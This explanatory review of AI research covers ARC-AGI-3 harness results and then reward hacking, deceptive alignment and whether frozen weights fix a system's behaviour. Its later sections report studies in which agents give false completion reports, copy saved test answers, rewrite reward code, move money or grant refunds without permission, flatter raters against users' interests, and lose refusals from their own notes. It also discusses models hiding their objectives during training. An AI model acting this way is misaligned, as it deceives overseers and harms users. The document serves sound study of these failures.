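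The weights and the games were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the model was learning during play and that the official harness was erasing much of what it learned. OpenAI doesn't give scores for each change alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The size of the effect may also depend on training. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in context, so the official harness removed reasoning they had learned to rely on. A model trained to put everything important in its notes might lose much less.

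In its September tests, ARC Prize varied the memory and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
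| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and from 54.8% to 99.9% at high effort. People often compare the 99.9% with the 62.7%, but those scores come from different effort settings. Scores with the adapter barely change with effort, so the high-effort run's lead over the others may be chance.

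With notes alone, effort made a large difference, probably because the model had to reconstruct more of its thinking on each turn. The exception was the "none" setting, which scored twice as high as "low". ARC Prize does not explain why. The adapter also raised the score at "none" by more than 60 points, even though a model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the adapter manages the rest of the conversation.

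Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. Gemini 4 Argon's scores in December show a similar gap, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% by writing good notes, much like the written reflections that some agents in the previous section used.

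The adapter also made GPT-6 Astra more efficient than people. At maximum effort, the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. Once leading models work out a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected before the launch that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more experiments than a person.

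This comparison counts only actions, so the model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The maximum-effort run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### A shorthand for each game

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of what it learned. They list objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation the model invented as it played. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in the right order. Others match each operation to the coordinates of the control that performs it.

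ARC Prize calls these notes a symbolic world model, meaning a description of the game precise enough to predict what an action will do. They are better evidence than an explanation written after the game, because in the Standard harness a conclusion carried over to the next turn only if it was in the notes. The notes may still leave out a good deal, since the adapter's much higher scores suggest that the model couldn't fit everything useful into them or didn't recognise what it would need later.

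ARC Prize also ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. The model built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving guards. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The model stored everything it learned this way in files that it could read and run.

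### Schema and AVO

A harness can also make a model work this way. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes rules for how each action changes the objects, tests the rules against the record of play, and uses the program to plan. If the program predicts that a block will move one cell but the block slides to the wall, the model has to correct the rule before relying on it again.

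With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model has therefore had three very different scores on the same games.

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Public score |
|---|---|
| Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest messages deleted | 13.3% |
| Its private reasoning as well, with summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| Schema's procedure for writing and testing a program of the game | 95.35% |

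The last score partly reflects second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran at a higher effort setting every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They did the same with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and reached 98.98%. Retries alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 38% to 95%.

NVIDIA (2026) got a similar result without requiring the model to write a program of the game. Its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels. AVO gives the model a persistent memory and tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips, where the agent explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions of its code. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA changed the tools and the evaluation method but kept the same underlying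 agent.

Part of the new interface drew on VISTA, an earlier harness for these games, and AVO used 12% fewer actions than VISTA. NVIDIA chose not to build in an explicit model of each game because it wanted to test AVO as a general-purpose system. Schema's procedure is therefore not the only way to reach a very high score. Schema and AVO both keep a lasting record of the game and have a way to test ideas against it.

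A model can keep a record without rereading all of it. Strands Agents, a software toolkit, scored 99.95% with a harness based on PRO-LONG, which stores the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. The agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. In the research behind PRO-LONG, this approach used between a sixth and a quarter as many billed tokens as Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores.

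### Model or harness?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September, advertised the 99.9% score without mentioning the Standard result in the same sentence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Constantin also criticised the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had used the adapter.

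That comparison is unfair, but the title of Constantin's article is exaggerated. The best score in the Standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is a very large improvement in the model. Better memory settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

The argument for a minimal harness is that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that human testers solved the games without preparation or outside tools. The foundation also had evidence that specialised harnesses don't always transfer to other games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored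 0% with or without it.

OpenAI replies that retained reasoning and compaction are general features, which its products use for all kinds of work, and that tests should match how people use the models. The comparison with human players supports this, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. A model that loses its reasoning after every action has a handicap that the human testers didn't have. By the same standard, a harness that lets the model run code gives it an advantage, because the testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

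The Provider Adapter's scores are stronger evidence of general learning than those of Schema and AVO, because it contains no strategies for these games and was tested on semi-private ones. Schema and AVO were tested on public games, which their designers could study. Their results show that models from the summer of 2026 could master nearly all the public games with enough support, but leave open how the same systems would do on the private ones.

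Harness developers disagree about what matters. NVIDIA presents AVO's result as proof that system design can matter as much as the model. Tufa Labs credits better base models and the ability to read images. Its entry for an earlier prize in the 2026 competition used Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, which wrote and ran Python code while the software kept deleting its oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made results worse.

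The line between model and harness also changes over time. The technical report predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems, as they had with chain of thought. ARC Prize now publishes Standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side. Each score measures a model together with a particular memory setup, which makes it harder to tell what the weights alone can do.

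ARC Prize doesn't consider even a perfect score proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Feedback is much less reliable in other work. After GPT-6.2 Astra's release, TecStudio reported complaints that on long tasks the model stopped to ask odd questions and repeated steps in a loop. It scored 53 on one index of coding ability, the same as its predecessor.

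## When adaptation raises the score but not the quality of the work

An agent that learns from feedback gets better at whatever the feedback measures. In a game with fixed rules, that usually means playing well. In most other work, the score only stands in for what people want. For example, a company may want posts that inform its customers but measure how many people respond to them. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an AI system raises such a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

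Reward hacking is best known as a training problem, since training can build it into a model's weights. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes this from reward hacking during use, when the weights are fixed and the model adapts through its context.

### Chasing engagement

Alexander Pan and colleagues named the second kind in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, a language model read its earlier social media posts and rewrote them to attract more engagement. Engagement and toxicity both rose over the rounds. Nobody had asked for hostile posts, but the feedback didn't penalize them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this among the risks for any agent that processes its own previous outputs.

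Pan and colleagues described two ways adaptation can raise the score but not the quality of the work. In output refinement, the model keeps revising a product, such as a post, and the side effects grow with the score. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach after meeting an obstacle. For example, a banking agent that can't pay a bill because the account is empty might take the money from another account without permission. Testing only a model's first response would miss both problems.

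*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes cruder cases from a system that repeatedly revises and tests its own agents. In early runs, agents found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. The researchers could tell because the agents passed a test case that an agent could pass only by cheating. In another case, a revision with no real content raised the score without breaking any rules.

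### Correct programs and wrong tests

A model can also make its work worse by trusting bad feedback. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a program, read the result of one test it had failed, and revised it over several rounds. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two visible tests, so a correct program would fail both. Hidden tests with correct answers measured whether the program worked.

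All six models had lower success rates after revising their programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving its programs when all the visible tests were correct, but kept making them worse when two were wrong. GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then often reversed the change when it next saw a correct one. In one example, a model's first program passed every correct test, but after reading a wrong one, the model wrote a program that passed that test and failed most of the hidden ones.

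Crude tricks, such as hardcoding the expected answer for one input, were fairly rare for most models. More often, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and began to solve a different one. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, since a failed test is normally good evidence of a bug. But the wrong tests contradicted the problem statement, so a careful programmer could have rejected them.

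Training models to write better code made them easier to mislead with wrong tests. Qwen3 8B made 229 such errors before reinforcement learning and 855 afterwards. (GPT-5 classified the errors and agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 they checked by hand.) When the training also included wrong tests, the number fell to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests. Kwon and colleagues found that small models may ignore numerical scores, but a failed test shows a model exactly what output it is supposed to produce.

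### Reflection and false reports

Written reflection helps an agent work out why it scored badly, but if an honest answer scored badly, reflection can lead the agent to a dishonest one. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four OpenAI models that had been through ordinary safety training.

In the main task, a user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. The model did not do some of the items assigned to it, and it is too late to do them. It gets a high reward only if it reports that the checklist is complete. After a low reward, it writes a reflection on how to improve and tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections in context.

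GPT-4o mini never gamed the task in 10,240 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of sessions with reflection, and the rate for other models reached 97% of sessions. In single attempts, GPT-4o gamed the task 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%. Having more attempts doesn't explain the difference, because at o1-mini's rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false report only about 10% of the time. More capable models generally found the dishonest answer sooner and more often.

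Because the task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, the experiment shows that models can discover a dishonest strategy under pressure, but not how often they would choose it if honest work could also earn a high reward. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the instruction to improve, since both imply that the honest answer was wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. Its agents, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly edit and score a machine learning program, and can raise the score either by improving it or by taking a forbidden shortcut.

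The most extreme behaviour that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested was a model rewriting the code that calculated its reward. No model did this through reflection alone. GPT-4o mini did it only after the researchers fine-tuned it on high-scoring attempts from sessions with reflection, and even then very rarely. It never did it after fine-tuning on single attempts. If developers train a model on records of successful sessions, a strategy it discovered during a session can therefore end up in its weights.

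### Experience that makes an agent less safe

Notes that an agent writes during legitimate work can weaken its safeguards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through three rounds of software repair tasks and write down useful strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code. Using the notes lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the success rate of the harmful requests from 0.6% to 20.6%.

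The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the context. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%. Most of the drop remained, so following the memories too closely explains only part of it. The memories may have made every request look like another coding problem to solve.

An agent that remembers ratings can also learn to please whoever gives them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave each one to an agent along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent offered only reassurance and breathing advice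 to someone who had been shot. No model behaved this way without the history. Because the researchers designed the histories, the figure measures how easily a misleading history can influence a model, not how often agents would build up such a history in normal use.

In a longer simulation, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. When Shao and colleagues studied models that train their own weights, safety declined gradually instead. In-context learning can be very fast, so a single misleading result may be enough to change an agent's behaviour.

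When an agent reuses a tool it wrote, it can carry mistakes from one task to another. In 25 tests, an agent first did a harmless task for which it could write a small program, then a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because either the program had a flaw or the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. It later used the program on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. These tests show that agents often fail to check whether an old tool suits a new purpose. They don't show that saving a tool makes it less secure, since models also write insecure code when they have no saved tools.

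The way software organises a model's work can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to find a better procedure for a coding agent. The resulting procedure generates three answers independently and then selects among them. With it, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

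### Lessons that stop being true

The refund rule was a bad lesson from the start. Other lessons are correct when an agent learns them but become wrong later, because prices, rules or the software it uses have changed. The agent's old records are then misleading, even though they accurately describe what happened.

Run and Ding judge each item in the context by its effect on the decision the agent has to make now. For an item c in the context C, they define its value at time t as

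ν_t(c) = E[Q_t(s, a | C) − Q_t(s, a | C without c)],

where Q_t is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes action a in state s. The value is positive when the item helps and negative when the agent would do better without it. It can change from positive to negative without any change to the item itself. A recent record of excellent play is misleading if the controls now do something else. An old record can become useful again if earlier conditions return.

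Old evidence can keep an agent choosing the worse option after conditions change. In a hypothetical bandit, arm A has won 80 of 100 pulls and arm B has won 4 of 10, so the agent prefers A. Then A's chance of winning falls from 80% to 20%, while B's stays at 40%. If the agent always picks the arm with the higher overall average, it will typically pull A another 200 times before switching and miss about 40 wins. If it averages only the last 20 pulls of each arm, it will switch after about 14 pulls and miss about 3 wins.

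Forgetting also has drawbacks. An average over 20 pulls is less reliable than one over 100, so the agent may abandon a good arm after a run of bad luck. It also won't detect a recovery in A unless it still tries A occasionally.

An agent with frozen weights needs some way to discount old evidence. It can learn one in training, as Wang and colleagues' 2016 network did when it gave more weight to recent results in fast-changing bandits. Otherwise, the harness has to select which evidence to remove from the context. Run and Ding point out that a failure after a change may come from this selection rather than from the model's lack of ability.

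Average scores can hide such failures. An agent that does very well between changes and badly after each one may have the same average as an agent that adapts quickly. Run and Ding therefore recommend measuring how fast performance recovers after a change, and whether the agent can reuse old experience when earlier conditions return. They also warn that an average over many runs may not describe any single agent, because early bad luck affects the evidence an agent has later.

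### A learner with its own objective

In all these cases, feedback or records misled the agent. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raised a different concern, that training might produce a network that pursues its own objective, different from the reward used to train it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Ordinary training is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Training selects a network for its performance, so the network's internal objective only has to produce good results on the training tasks.

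Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Looking for doors and looking for red things earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either objective. If it learned to look for red things, it would skilfully find the wrong objects in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects. The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is to prevent this mismatch between the agent's objective and the training reward. The outer alignment problem is to choose a training reward that matches what people want, and a reward based on engagement doesn't.

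They also argue that varied training tasks favour internal optimisers. In their simplified model, training has a total optimisation power of P to spend. Building an internal optimiser of strength x uses up f(x), and what is left is spread over N kinds of task. Each task then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and an internal optimiser of strength 20 takes 500 of it to build. With 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 100 without the optimiser and 50 + 20 = 70 with it, so the optimiser isn't worth building. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without it and 5 + 20 = 25 with it. This resembles the results for OmniRL, which learned to handle new worlds only after training on a great many. The model assumes that every kind of task needs a completely different policy, which Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

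The most worrying possibility they discuss is deceptive alignment. A network might have an objective different from the one it was trained for, but behave well during training to avoid being modified, then pursue its own objective once that risk had passed. They note that giving a system more memories than it had in training could be enough for it to notice that it was no longer in training. They present this as a speculative risk from systems more advanced than the networks of 2019.

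### Do in-context learners qualify?

Hubinger and colleagues considered the 2016 networks of Duan and Wang the closest existing research to mesa-optimizers. A 2020 blog post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, helped start a debate about how close they were. Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, had explained in an interview that a second learning algorithm had emerged in a network his group was training, although the group had not set out to create one. The post took this as a sign that learning algorithms might often produce others.

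One commenter objected that the result follows from basic theory. If an agent can't see which arm of a bandit is best, any good policy must depend on past rewards. Successful training will therefore produce a policy that appears to learn, whether or not the network searches for anything. Hubinger and colleagues' definition supports this objection, because it depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. The win-stay rule, for example, adapts to rewards but contains no objective.

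Another commenter suggested that the network might just favour whatever had given the most reward in the last few steps. A third replied that such networks seem to keep track of the evidence that an ideal Bayesian agent would need. Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit supports the reply, since a rule that favours recent rewards wouldn't begin with the informative arm, which gave little reward. But the result shows only that the network had learned an effective strategy for using information, which it could apply without search.

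*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* raises a similar objection to algorithm distillation. An agent can do well in Dark Room with a simple rule: if an earlier episode ended at the goal, go back there, and otherwise wander around. According to the post, a network trained on Dark Room would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer if it could learn a substantially different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

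In the comments, the post's author also predicted that in-context reinforcement learning would add very little to what models gain from training, because so little experience fits in the context. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against this, since better memory settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

OmniRL comes close to the test proposed in the post, since it learned several standard problems it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that a network can contain a fairly general learning procedure, but not that it searches for ways to achieve an internal objective. Studies of networks' internal activity haven't settled this question either. Demircan and colleagues found signals of prediction error in a language model, which suggests a method for learning values, while Fang and Rajan's maze solvers did not seem to plan their routes.

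Language agents make the question harder because they can search for new strategies in writing. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiment, models considered why they had scored badly, thought of another strategy and tried it, and they started giving false reports. This isn't evidence of a hidden goal in the weights, because the objective came from the prompt and the reward.

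## Whether fixed weights amount to a fixed specification

The customer service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds had passed earlier safety checks, and its weights were the same after round 60 as before it. A specification states, before a system is used, what the system will and will not be able to do. If an agent can change this much while its weights stay the same, it isn't obvious what a specification could guarantee. One well-known plan for safe AI relies heavily on such guarantees.

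### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that keeps improving itself. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from many separate services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services develop new ones, so when a customer needs something that no existing service can do, the system as a whole can build, test and release one that can.

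Drexler wants to separate learning from performance. He draws a comparison with a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve hard problems. He points out that AI developers routinely separate the two, so each release can be a "fixed, stable software object" that developers can test thoroughly before anyone uses it. He writes that with standard reinforcement learning methods, "a trained agent learns nothing by acting".

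He doesn't ask for a formal definition of each task. Nobody wrote one for translation, yet translation systems still stick to translating because of their training data, objective and limited resources. Without a formal definition, testing has to show what a service actually does, and a test result holds only as long as the tested system stays the same.

Services can still improve with use, but the developer does the learning. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, at a time when Tesla was equipping about 100,000 cars a year for self-driving. The cars send their driving data to the developer, which uses it to train better software, tests the software and sends it to every car. If there are N cars and the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, the chance that any particular car runs into a given error is at most 1/N.

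Drexler cites the 2016 networks of Duan and Wang in a list of things besides agents that reinforcement learning can produce. These networks fit awkwardly into his scheme because they are finished products that still learn by acting. He allows that a single system can combine learning and action, but claims that it doesn't have to and that separating them can work better.

### What the critics thought was missing

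Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that developers would keep the two apart. He argued that many services would need similar abilities, so merging them would be more efficient. A merged system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, because it wouldn't need repeated retraining. Ngo argued that such a system would be the kind of general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary, rather than a service, and that meta-learning "doesn't fit naturally into CAIS". He also objected more broadly that powerful services are hard to make safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

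Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of a report, defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. He accepted that a trained agent can run without learning, but said the agents people worry about are those that learn or plan while in use, perhaps because training taught them to learn or because they have an external memory.

Shah also defended Drexler's picture in the discussion below the summary, but in-context learning weakens his argument. A commenter worried that a capable service would find a way out of its restrictions. Shah replied that, in Drexler's picture, a system is competent only at things it has practised. A first, clumsy attempt to break out wouldn't help with the task, so training would make further attempts less likely. With frozen weights, this training doesn't happen during use. In McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist experiment,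 the only correction came from a reward that favoured the false report.

A later essay, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, adds that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. After reading the report, the essayist had imagined a separate model trained from scratch for each task. With a foundation model, the same weights can translate in one session and write software in the next, depending on the prompt. The context therefore determines which service the customer gets, even before the model has learned anything from experience.

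### The same weights with different histories

On one view, experience determines what a system with fixed weights can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what it could remember, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe once it had notes from its own work. Testing either system with an empty context would have revealed little about how it would behave later.

A decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict the best action, shows the problem most clearly. Chen and colleagues note that its action probabilities with an empty context can be read as its prior, or its assumptions before it has any evidence. Two such networks could both start by giving each arm of a ten-armed bandit a probability of one tenth. A test of their first choices couldn't distinguish them, even if one later found the best arm and the other kept choosing at random forever.

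If the cars in Drexler's fleet learn in context and keep separate memories, a hundred thousand copies with the same weights can have up to a hundred thousand different histories. The developer can still send new weights to every car, but new weights don't delete a wrong lesson from one car's notes, and the tests before release can't have covered notes written later.

### A fixed function

An old reply to this argument comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing asked how the rules of a learning machine can change if they ought to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay the same, and that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws for centuries under a constitution that says how to do it.

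For a frozen model, the permanent rule is a function f that takes a history h and returns the probabilities of the next action. The weights determine f(h) for every history that fits in the context, including those that never occur. At release, f therefore already specified how the refund agent would behave after round 60, given its history up to that point. The agent's experience determined which histories f was applied to, but did not change f.

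This is correct as long as h includes everything the model reads and the software around the model stays the same. Software that picks which notes to retrieve, or summarises a long conversation, affects what the agent does after a given series of events. If a company changes that software, it changes the agent's behaviour even though the weights stay fixed.

But a function can be fixed without anyone knowing what it does. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a number they hadn't tried. Anyone who had the program could have run it to find out. The developer of a frozen model can also run it, but each run shows only how the model responds to one history.

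### Counting the histories

When an agent plays a ten-armed bandit in which each pull wins or loses, each pull adds one of 20 possible entries to the record (ten arms times two results). After 100 pulls, there are 20¹⁰⁰ possible records, or about 10¹³⁰.

An ideal Bayesian learner can ignore nearly all the differences between these histories. If the arms' chances of winning stay the same, only the number of wins and losses for each arm matters. That makes 20 counts that add up to 100. Each possible set of counts corresponds to a row of 100 dots and 19 dividers, where the dividers split the dots into 20 groups. The dividers can occupy any 19 of the 119 positions, so there are C(119, 19), or about 5 × 10²¹, cases. If the learner also starts with no preference among the arms, renumbering the arms only renumbers its choices, and the total falls to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

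| What can affect the learner's next choice | Cases after 100 pulls | Time to check them all at a trillion per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full record, in order | 10¹³⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹⁰ years |
| Wins and losses on each arm | 5 × 10²¹ | 156 years |
| Wins and losses, with interchangeable arms | 2 × 10¹⁵ | half an hour |

An evaluator can use the lower rows only if the network's choices do not depend on the rest of the record. The trained networks that Chen and colleagues tested failed this condition. Even passing would have been weak evidence of meeting it, because the tests looked for an average shift over thousands of bandits. A network could respond to the order of events in many individual records and still pass if the shifts cancelled out. The last row also requires the network to treat the arms alike. Laskin and colleagues trained on bandits that usually favoured the odd-numbered arms,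 so there is no reason to expect this of a network with that training.

How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models respond to irrelevant changes of order, and they measure how much this worsens predictions. They had Qwen2.5 models read a series of zeros and ones and predict the next digit, with 1% uniform guessing mixed into the predictions. After 256 digits, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than an ideal Bayesian predictor by 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011. For comparison, guessing the result of a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit.

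They also prove that a model with a low cost can't be very sensitive to order. If two orderings of the same symbols lead to predictions that differ by D, the average of D² is at most twice the cost, measured in natural units. For the smaller model, the typical difference is therefore at most about 17 percentage points. The real figure may be much lower, but the low average cost alone doesn't rule out noticeable changes in individual answers. Small differences can also grow when the model acts rather than just predicts, because an agent that pulls a different arm gets different evidence for its later choices.

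A trained network can be nearly insensitive to the order of its context. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one whose predictions barely changed when researchers reordered the context in ten ways for each of 60 test cases. A designer can also eliminate order sensitivity completely by hiding the order from the network. If rewards are win-or-lose, the network then has only the counts to base its choices on. Zighem and Vie's network, which reads a table instead of the full history, has this property.

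*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that when the examples are independent draws from one unchanging task, averaging a model's predictions over every possible order never raises its expected error. In theory, then, ignoring order does no harm in that case. But if the task can change, the agent needs to know which results are recent, and a table of totals doesn't include that information.

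A huge number of possible histories isn't a problem in itself. There are also about 10⁶⁰ possible records when the win-stay rule is used for 100 pulls on two arms, yet one sentence is enough to predict every choice. Researchers rarely have such a sentence for a trained network. Fang and Rajan's account of how their maze solvers choose a move comes close, but it took a detailed study of small networks on small mazes.

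### What a developer can promise

A developer who promises a fixed specification could be describing the function, the performance at release or the way the system learns.

The function is the easiest to guarantee and the least informative. It stays the same as long as nobody changes the weights or the surrounding software, so after an accident, investigators with a complete log can give the model the same history and get the same action probabilities. Before the accident, anyone testing the model would have had to guess which history to try.

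Most benchmarks measure performance at release, and their results continue to apply if the software returns the system to the tested state before each new task. Drexler points out that memory in a digital system is physically distinct, so designers can separate the performance of one task from learning that accumulates across tasks. Wiping the context after each task turns an in-context learner back into something like one of his services. But it can still learn within a task, and a single game or software project may be long enough for it to learn a great deal.

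Wiping the context also discards knowledge specific to one setting, which central learning can't replace. Cars share roads, so one car's experience helps the others, but the hidden goal in one maze or the odd column names in one company's database may never come up anywhere else. An agent has to learn such things on the spot, and customers will want it to remember them. This seems a stronger reason than Ngo's to expect agents to learn during use, because it holds even if separate services are as efficient as a unified agent.

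A guarantee about learning would describe how performance changes with experience over some class of tasks, for example by bounding regret. Robbins knew his second rule, so he could prove that its loss per toss shrinks to zero for any two coins. The regret bound for decision-pretrained transformers also has a proof, but the proof assumes an ideal network and tasks that its training covered, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to real networks.

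Measurement alone can support a weaker guarantee. In the ten-armed example, regret over 100 pulls always lies between 0 and 100. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 such bandits at random and runs the network on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the network's true average regret on bandits drawn this way is within 4.3 of the measured average, with at least 95% confidence. With 10,000 bandits, the margin is 1.4. These margins don't depend on the number of possible records, so testing can still estimate average regret even though it can't cover all 10¹³⁰ of them.

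The measured average applies only to bandits drawn in the same way and to sessions of the same length. Length can matter a lot. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether language models' predictions drift in a foreseeable direction as the models extend a record themselves. On win-or-lose data, most models passed when they extended the record by half its length but clearly failed over longer stretches, so the short test alone would have missed this.

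Low regret also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A better learner than the refund agent would have had a better regret bound, but it would also have discovered sooner that refunds bring high ratings.

### Revealing or acquiring abilities

Some researchers think that a prompt only brings out abilities the model learned in training. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) formalizes this view. It assumes that the pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks and that a hidden variable determines the current task. It proves, for a simple kind of language model, that adding examples to the prompt reveals a task the model has already learned. If agents work the same way, a developer could in principle list an agent's abilities before release by finding a prompt that brings out each one.

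In one sense, fixed weights must amount to a fixed specification, because a fixed function contains every response the model will ever give. No experiment could count against the view in that sense. To test it, researchers need a case where the session supplies something that training can't have supplied.

Suppose that after training ends, an experimenter takes 50 unfamiliar symbols and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the correct response is left or right. A model that has seen the answers for 20 of them should get those 20 right and guess on the other 30, for an average score of 35. If its score keeps following this pattern as it sees more answers, the knowledge comes from the session. If it gets all 50 right after 20 examples, it must have got the other answers from somewhere else.

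Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, and the table of symbols contains 50 bits, so no agent could reliably learn the whole table from fewer than 50 wins and losses. An agent that masters a complicated task after only a few rewards must get most of the information it needs from its weights or from its other observations.

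Learning a table is a modest achievement, however, because the model already had the procedure for looking up answers at release and the session only supplies the answers. In Continual-ARC, for instance, notes on old puzzles gave no measurable help with new ones. To show that an agent had acquired a skill, an experimenter would have to find that practice on some tasks improved its performance on others that share no specific facts with them. CLIN's gains on new ScienceWorld tasks may be an example, though general advice could also have prompted the model to use a skill it already had.

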